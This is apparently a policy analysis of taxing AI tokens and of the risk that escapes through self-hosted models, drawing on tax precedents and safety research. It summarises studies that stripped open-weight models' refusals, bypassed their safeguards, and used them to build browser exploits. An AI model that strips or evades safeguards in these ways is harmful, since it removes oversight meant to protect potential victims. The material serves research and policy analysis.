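American states have long asked buyers to declare purchases that sellers did not tax. Someone who buys a desk from a seller who charges no sales tax usually owes their home state a use tax at the same rate as its sales tax. Before the Wayfair ruling and the marketplace laws, use tax covered a large amount of online and mail-order shopping.

Hardly any households paid use tax. Many states put a line for it on the income tax return, but a 2015 survey by the Minnesota House of Representatives' research department found that only about 2% of returns in those states reported any. Most people probably didn't know about the tax or had no record of what they owed, and the sums were too small for states to pursue.

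Cars are the exception because an owner has to register a car before driving it, and the state can demand the tax at that point. A tax on self-hosted AI can't be collected this way because nobody has to register a model before running it.

Businesses pay a much larger share of the use tax they owe than households do. When Washington State's tax department audited random samples of registered businesses, it found roughly a quarter of the use tax unpaid, compared with one or two percent of the sales tax. Businesses keep their purchase invoices, so an auditor can look for ones that charged no sales tax. An insurer that runs its own model gets no invoices for its tokens, so compliance with a self-assessed token tax would probably be worse than with use tax unless the law required companies to keep logs.

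California used to require many service businesses with at least $100,000 in annual receipts to register and file a use tax return, even if they owed nothing. Since 2024, the requirement has instead applied to businesses with more than $10,000 a year in purchases on which use tax is due. The newer rule spares businesses with nothing to declare, but the state can't tell from a company's size whether it should have filed. A threshold based on token use would have the same weakness, since only the company would know whether it had crossed it.

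### VAT on services a business supplies to itself

The Cato Institute objects that taxes on AI inputs reward firms for minimizing those inputs instead of producing efficiently. Firms can minimize them by self-hosting, and European VAT law has a rule for the same problem with other services.

Most businesses can reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases, so VAT doesn't affect whether they buy a service or provide it internally. Banks, insurers and hospitals often can't, because much of what they sell is exempt from VAT. If a bank pays an outside firm €100,000 for cleaning and VAT is 20%, the tax costs it €20,000. If it employs its own cleaners, it pays no VAT on their wages. European VAT already gives banks the same reason to self-host AI, because they pay VAT on tokens from a provider, while self-hosting avoids the VAT on the engineers' labor and the provider's profit.

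Article 27 of the EU's VAT Directive allows countries to remove this advantage. To prevent distortion of competition, a country may treat a service that a business performs for itself as if the business had sold it, provided that the business could not have fully reclaimed the VAT on the same service if it had bought it from another supplier. Under the directive, the taxable amount is the open market value, meaning what an independent supplier would charge. If no comparable service exists, the value must be at least the full cost of providing it.

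This would settle part of the insurer's valuation problem. Since other companies sell tokens from Kimi K3, their price would be the starting point, and the server's cost would matter only for a model with no comparable seller. The insurer could also normally reclaim VAT on the server to the extent it used the server for the taxed service, so it wouldn't pay twice.

Britain has applied a similar rule to construction since 1989. A business that uses its own workers to put up a building for itself can owe VAT on work worth at least £100,000. A building is hard to hide and usually needs planning permission, so an inspector can find it without the owner's help. A private cluster is easier to hide than a building, but inspectors could find it much more easily than the tokens it produces.

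### Charges on self-generated electricity

Solar panels raise almost the same issue as self-hosting. Households and companies that generate their own power buy less from the grid, so they pay less of the charges that utilities add to each kilowatt-hour. Spain and Germany both tried to charge for the electricity that people generated and used themselves.

Spain's version, which opponents called the "sun tax", began in 2015. Small consumers, with connections of up to 10 kilowatts, were exempt from the charge on each kilowatt-hour they generated and used, but registration was still burdensome. When the government abolished the charge in October 2018, only about a thousand installations were on the official register, while Germany had more than a million. Presumably some Spaniards had been put off buying panels and others had installed them without registering them, but the register alone can't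 show how many did each.

Germany was more successful. From August 2014, owners of most new generators paid 30% of the national renewable energy surcharge on the power they used themselves, and the share reached 40% in 2017, or about 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Companies had a financial reason to report their use on time, because those that didn't could lose the discount and owe the full surcharge. Approved meters measured the power, and their readings were harder for owners to alter than a software log.

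Germany, too, exempted small systems, of up to 10 kilowatts. Without the exemption, a family that used 3,000 kilowatt-hours of its own solar power a year would have owed about €83, and the cost of an extra meter and the paperwork would have used up much of that. The exemption depended mainly on the size of the system, so officials could usually tell who qualified without measuring anyone's use. Partly because of the limit, many people installed systems just under 10 kilowatts on roofs that had room for more. Germany raised the limit to 30 kilowatts in 2021.

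To avoid Germany's electricity surcharge, some large companies leased a share, or "slice", of a power plant that someone else ran, and then argued that they were generating their own electricity. Grid operators challenged these arrangements in court, and parliament eventually offered a settlement. Germany stopped charging the surcharge in July 2022. A company that leases a slice of somebody else's data center could similarly claim that it does or doesn't generate its own tokens, whichever would lower its tax.

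### Companies and households

A self-assessed tax would work best on large companies with audited accounts, expensive servers and many employees who know what the servers do. The law could encourage them to keep records by presuming that any server without a reliable log was fully used, as with the chip tax described earlier. At 41 cents per million tokens and a rate of 2%, the insurer would then owe about $4,140 instead of $1,640.

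The law should probably exempt companies whose AI hardware cost less than a set amount, which accountants can check. This would exempt some risky use. A security firm with four employees might need only a few graphics cards, and its owners could hide their AI use much more easily than a large insurer could. Large companies would also leave some use undeclared, because an employee may run a model on a personal laptop without telling anyone at work.

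Households don't keep the audited accounts and depreciation records that the method relies on for companies, and checking a return could mean searching a private computer. The student who uses a million tokens a month would owe about 10 cents a year at the rates in the example. The owner of the home server with two graphics cards would owe about $680, or $130 if the tax left out cached input, but finding that person could mean investigating thousands of people who only play games. H.R. 10044 would probably not apply to either of them, since a household using a model for itself has no payroll to cut. A government that wanted to charge households would do better with a levy on devices, which requires no tax return.

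## How much risk escapes the tax

A tax that misses a tenth of all AI use might miss much more or much less than a tenth of the risk. A student's laptop and a criminal's rented server can each process a million untaxed tokens, with very different chances of hurting anyone. This difference matters if the tax is meant to correct for harm, though not if the government only wants revenue.

### From a share of tokens to a share of risk

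Let s be the share of tokens that escapes the tax, and let k be the average risk of an untaxed token divided by the average risk of a taxed one. If each taxed token carries one unit of risk, taxed use contributes 1 − s units and untaxed use contributes sk, so

> share of risk that escapes = sk ÷ (sk + 1 − s)

The table shows the result for several values.

| Untaxed share of tokens (s) | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
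| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 8% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

As explained earlier, nobody knows s, and k is even harder to estimate because a few high-risk users can greatly raise the average. Suppose 1% of untaxed tokens come from people who self-host to avoid oversight, and these tokens are each 1,000 times as risky as a taxed one. Suppose the other 99% are half as risky as taxed tokens because they come from small models doing routine work, such as sorting invoices. Then k is about 10.5. If a tenth of all tokens were untaxed, about 54% of the risk would escape the tax, and nearly all of that would come from the people avoiding oversight, who produce only 0.1% of all tokens.

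The k in this formula covers all untaxed use, including use by people who were never going to pay the tax. The leakage formula should include only the harm from use that a tax drives away from providers. A company that buys a server to save money on claims processing probably adds little risk, so a tax could cause very little harmful leakage even if existing self-hosters were dangerous on average.

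The value of k also differs for each kind of harm. A gaming PC is well suited to making fake nude photographs but not to attacking a thousand companies at once.

### How far self-hosted models lag behind

Self-hosters can't use the best closed models, which lowers k for any harm that requires the newest abilities. Raschka measured an overall gap of 93 days on December 3, up from 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged four months on Epoch AI's own index, which is close to Mozilla's estimate.

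Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open-weight models in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

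Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions.

Models that fit on consumer hardware are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. There is no newer estimate, and this one predates Muse Glimmer and every other 2026 model.

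A lag only postpones harm. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models. If they use it well, an old model becomes less dangerous even though its weights don't change. But time doesn't reduce every risk. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent letter will still be able to write one in five years, because defenders can't fix people's susceptibility to fraud the way they fix software.

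The lag also doesn't measure the most advanced untaxed use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A lab's own use of such models escapes a token tax too, so untaxed use includes both a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone and the strongest systems in existence.

### Why large agent workloads need data centers

Many of the risks that people want to tax come from agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. A single agent may not need a data center. In one of AISI's tests, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The home server described earlier, with its two gaming cards, gets through that many in about two hours, mostly by reusing cached input.

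But that server runs a model with 27 billion parameters. The open-weight models that do best on such tests are far larger, and the biggest new ones keep getting bigger. scaling01 (2026) calculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. An enthusiast with several linked Mac Studios could load such a model, but would have trouble running many copies of an agent at once.

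Running a thousand agents at the same time would take 125 machines like the home server, which handles eight requests at once and runs the smaller model. In a data center, a B300 chip running Kimi K3 processes about 2,000 tokens a second. If each agent needs 25 tokens a second, thirteen chips in two servers are enough.

Devices are therefore a poor place to run a huge number of capable agents, but private clusters and rented machines can run them well and also escape a token tax. The tax reaches agents in a data center only if the data center belongs to an AI provider that sells tokens. The hardware needed per agent is also falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

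### What providers can do that self-hosters can avoid

An AI provider can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve its safeguards after an incident and withdraw a model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily and use the model where nobody is monitoring them, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. It also said these models have large benefits for research and business, particularly for people with few resources.

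Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with potential military uses in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but may have resisted manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

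In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Zhipu's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with free models, but their results agree with those of SaferAI, which has no product to sell.

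Not all of this evidence raises k, because many people use open-weight models through providers that owe the tax. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) bought access to GLM-5.3 and used it to attack test copies of the Firefox browser. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no provider stopped them. A 50-cent tax would have applied to every token they used. If providers of open-weight models don't monitor their customers, those customers are about as risky as self-hosters, and a criminal has little reason to set up a private server.

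The value of k also depends on who chooses to self-host. Hospitals and banks that keep their data on site lower it, and people who want to avoid being watched raise it. The SentinelLABS scan mentioned earlier found at least 201 machines, or about one in 900, with instructions designed to remove a model's safety limits. This is a small clue about who self-hosts, but it doesn't measure misuse. Novelists and security researchers also want models that don't refuse, while criminals are less likely than most people to leave a server visible to the whole internet.

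### Harms that researchers have counted

The clearest evidence of harm from downloaded models concerns fake images of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied Civitai, a site where people share image models. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most of these are small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw one person. Not all of the people depicted were celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

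The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were made to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Someone can make such a model in 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

The study counts models and downloads, but nobody can count the images people made with them. Uploaders had tagged only 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a reason to be discreet. The count also misses privately shared models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted on one dark web forum in a month. It examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and assessed nearly 3,000 as criminal images of child sexual abuse. It reported that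 offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

For this kind of harm k is probably well above 1, because closed image services usually filter their output. But a closed service without effective filters can also do great harm, even if a tax covers every image it produces. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

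The tax would also have been tiny compared with the harm. Senator Kelly's bill counts a one-megabyte picture as 250,000 tokens of text, so a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 12.5 cents per picture, which would not deter somebody who wants to humiliate a classmate.

The evidence on hacking is newer and mixed. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of the browser released between September 17 and October 26. It started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. Ament and colleagues spent about as much again on Google's Chrome browser and failed.

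Yet a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is reassuring about the summer, but Zhipu published GLM-5.3 only in August, and a wave of serious software flaws became public in October. The survey also misses attacks that companies never disclose to their customers, because it asks people about their own accounts.

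Before that wave, Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a disaster. By the end of October he largely stood by this, though he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. His best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal who can break into Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious page and make money from what it steals.

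### Testing the worst case

A developer can estimate the risk of publishing a model by modifying it the way an attacker would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this before the company released gpt-oss, its open-weight model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one of the same quality from scratch.

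They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none and performed about as well as before on general tests. Next they trained two specialised versions, one on biology with access to a web browser and one on hacking challenges. Overall, both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. The biology version answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

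OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either area. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tried harder to make the model dangerous than most developers do, and it published some unflattering results. For example, it reported that halving some of the biology material in the training data had no substantial effect on what the model could do.

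The results are now out of date as a guide to self-hosting in general. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025 and from a later generation than o3. AISI warns that its own hacking results can't support conclusions about other abilities, and the same caution applies to biology. But a test of gpt-oss doesn't show that the open-weight models of late 2026 are safe.

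### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked what gpt-oss would add to the models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of dangerous capability. They compared their modified version with unmodified rivals, so they probably overstated the difference.

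The marginal risk of a self-hosted model is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. Suppose a fraudster would succeed against 2% of targets using templates and a search engine, and against 3% using a self-hosted model. The model would be involved in every successful fraud but would cause only a third of them, so a count of crimes "involving AI" would be three times its actual effect.

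A tax on use should also reflect marginal risk. A release charge depends on what would happen if the developer kept the weights private, whereas a token tax depends on what the user would do instead of generating the next token. The tax prevents a third of the harm if the fraudster would go back to templates, but none if the fraudster would switch to an untaxed model that works just as well.

Measuring marginal risk can make a series of releases look safer than it is. If each of ten new models raises expected harm by 10% compared with the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the total rises 2.6-fold. Measuring from a fixed starting point, such as the tools that existed in 2022, would capture the whole increase, but it would also attribute to the tenth developer harm that the other nine had already made possible.

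Some self-hosted use reduces risk, because defenders use the same models as attackers. A company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own server to find flaws in its software protects its customers as well as itself. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. The value of k for hacking could therefore be low even if some self-hosters do serious damage.

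### How much of the possible gain a token tax achieves

Even a tax that covers every token prices risk only roughly, because harm per token varies so much. Jacobsen, Knittel, Sallee and van Benthem (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to measure how much this matters. Their method fits a straight line to a plot of each user's harm against the taxed quantity. The line's R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line explains. A perfect tax would charge each user exactly the harm they do. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the perfect tax's welfare gain that the best tax on the chosen quantity achieves.

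The loss from charging a user the wrong amount grows with the square of the error. If a user does $1,000 of harm a year and pays $600, the $400 gap encourages too much use. Doubling the gap doubles both the excess use and the average loss on each unit of it, so the total loss quadruples. The best tax therefore makes the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible, as the best-fitting line does.

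The conditions are strict. Demand curves must be straight lines, and a $100 error must change every user's activity by the same proportion. Any effect of one user's tax bill on another user's activity must be unrelated to the errors. The market must also have no other distortions.

The usual R² compares the tax with an equal flat charge on every user. Self-hosters would escape a flat charge too, so the example below fits the regression line through zero, which compares the tax with no tax.

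Suppose five users process one, two, three, four and five billion tokens a year. A million tokens normally causes 20 cents of harm, so the smallest user causes $200 of harm a year and the largest causes $1,000. The table shows what happens when one user moves to a private server or is more dangerous than the rest.

| Situation | Best tax per million tokens | Share of risk that escapes | Share of the possible gain achieved |
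| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five use a provider | 20 cents | 0% | 100% |
| The user with four billion tokens self-hosts | 20 cents | 27% | 71% |
| The same user self-hosts and does five times as much harm per token | 20 cents | 65% | 9% |
| All five use a provider, but the smallest does $4,000 of harm | 27 cents | 0% | 22% |

In the third case, 65% of the risk escapes the tax, but 91% of the possible gain is lost. The percentages differ because the errors are squared, so a single $4,000 error costs far more than several errors of a few hundred dollars.

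The last case weakens the argument for a token tax more, because the tax achieves less than a quarter of the possible gain even though nobody escapes it. The smallest user pays $269 for causing $4,000 of harm, while the largest pays about $1,345 for causing $1,000. Raising the rate would charge the dangerous user more, but it would overcharge everyone else by even more.

The four economists found a similar problem with cars. A tax based on fuel economy ignores how far people drive a car before scrapping it, and they calculated that this kind of policy achieves less than a third of the possible gain. Lifetime mileage probably varies much less from one car to another than harm does from one billion tokens to another.

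### Whether a tax would deter an attacker

The condition that everyone responds equally to a given charge is the least likely to hold for AI. Somebody planning a crime may not respond at all, in which case the tax does not reduce the risk they pose, even when the government collects it.

AISI estimates that 100 million tokens of GLM-5.2 cost $46. If GLM-5.3 costs about the same, the $1,000 spent on each attack in the Firefox experiment bought roughly 2.2 billion tokens. A flat tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add about $1,100 to that, and a 10% tax would add $100. The flat tax might deter a criminal who expected to make $2,000 from the attack, but it would not deter one who expected to make $20,000, or a foreign intelligence service.

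A tax is more effective against crimes that rely on volume. In 2008 researchers at the University of California diverted part of a criminal network's spam to measure its sales. Almost 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than a thousandth of a cent per message. If a spammer had a model write a separate 1,000-token message for every recipient, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add a twentieth of a cent to each, more than sixty times the sales it would bring in. But the spammer could avoid nearly all of the tax by sending everyone the same text, or by writing the messages with a small model on a home computer.

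Even a correctly set tax would be the wrong way to deal with catastrophic attacks. Suppose an attempt to cause a disaster uses 100 million tokens and has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, so the correct tax would be $100 per million tokens, 200 times the rate in Cuban's plan. A provider that couldn't recognise the attacker would have to charge every customer that rate. If it could recognise the attacker, it should block the account and call the police rather than charge the higher rate.

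Careless users are more likely to respond to a tax than malicious ones. A programmer who leaves unsupervised agents running all weekend gains little from the last few million tokens, and each token adds a small chance of an accident. A modest tax could persuade the programmer to stop the agents on Friday. When this kind of use moves to a private server, the government loses that deterrent.

The share of risk that escapes a tax can therefore be much larger than the share that collecting the tax would have prevented. If determined criminals account for nearly all the risk from self-hosted use, k is very high, but extending the tax to self-hosters would barely reduce the harm. If careless companies account for most of the risk, k may be lower, but extending the tax would reduce the harm more.

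### Clusters, rented machines and devices

Private clusters can run the best open-weight models for thousands of employees or agents, so they can cause the largest accidents. Most of their owners are established companies that already want to avoid accidents. If an insurer's agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can sue, and that threat makes the insurer bear some of the risk. The threat of a lawsuit works less well on a company with few assets. The four-person security firm described earlier could do millions of dollars of damage and go bankrupt, leaving its victims with almost nothing. A tax would add most where companies are careless and lawsuits can't recover the full loss. Neither a tax nor a lawsuit would reach clusters owned by foreign governments.

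Rented machines give the same abilities to people who can't afford a server. An attacker needs one for only a day or two. In the Firefox experiment, each attempt had at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. The compute provider can shut down a machine after a complaint, but it can't read the prompts as an AI provider can, and a stolen credit card may be enough to open a new account. Strong models, low cost and weak identification probably make rented machines the most dangerous route for hacking by small groups. A percentage tax on the rent would be easy to collect but would add only about $100 to a $1,000 attack.

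Personal devices matter least for large fleets of agents and most for abuse that needs only a small model. The fake images that Hawkins and colleagues studied are the best example, because a single graphics card can make them and its owner can work offline. Taxing such owners would be almost impossible, but far fewer people supplied the models. All the celebrity models on Civitai had been uploaded by 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975.

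In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Within two months, reporters at 404 Media found that users had reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.
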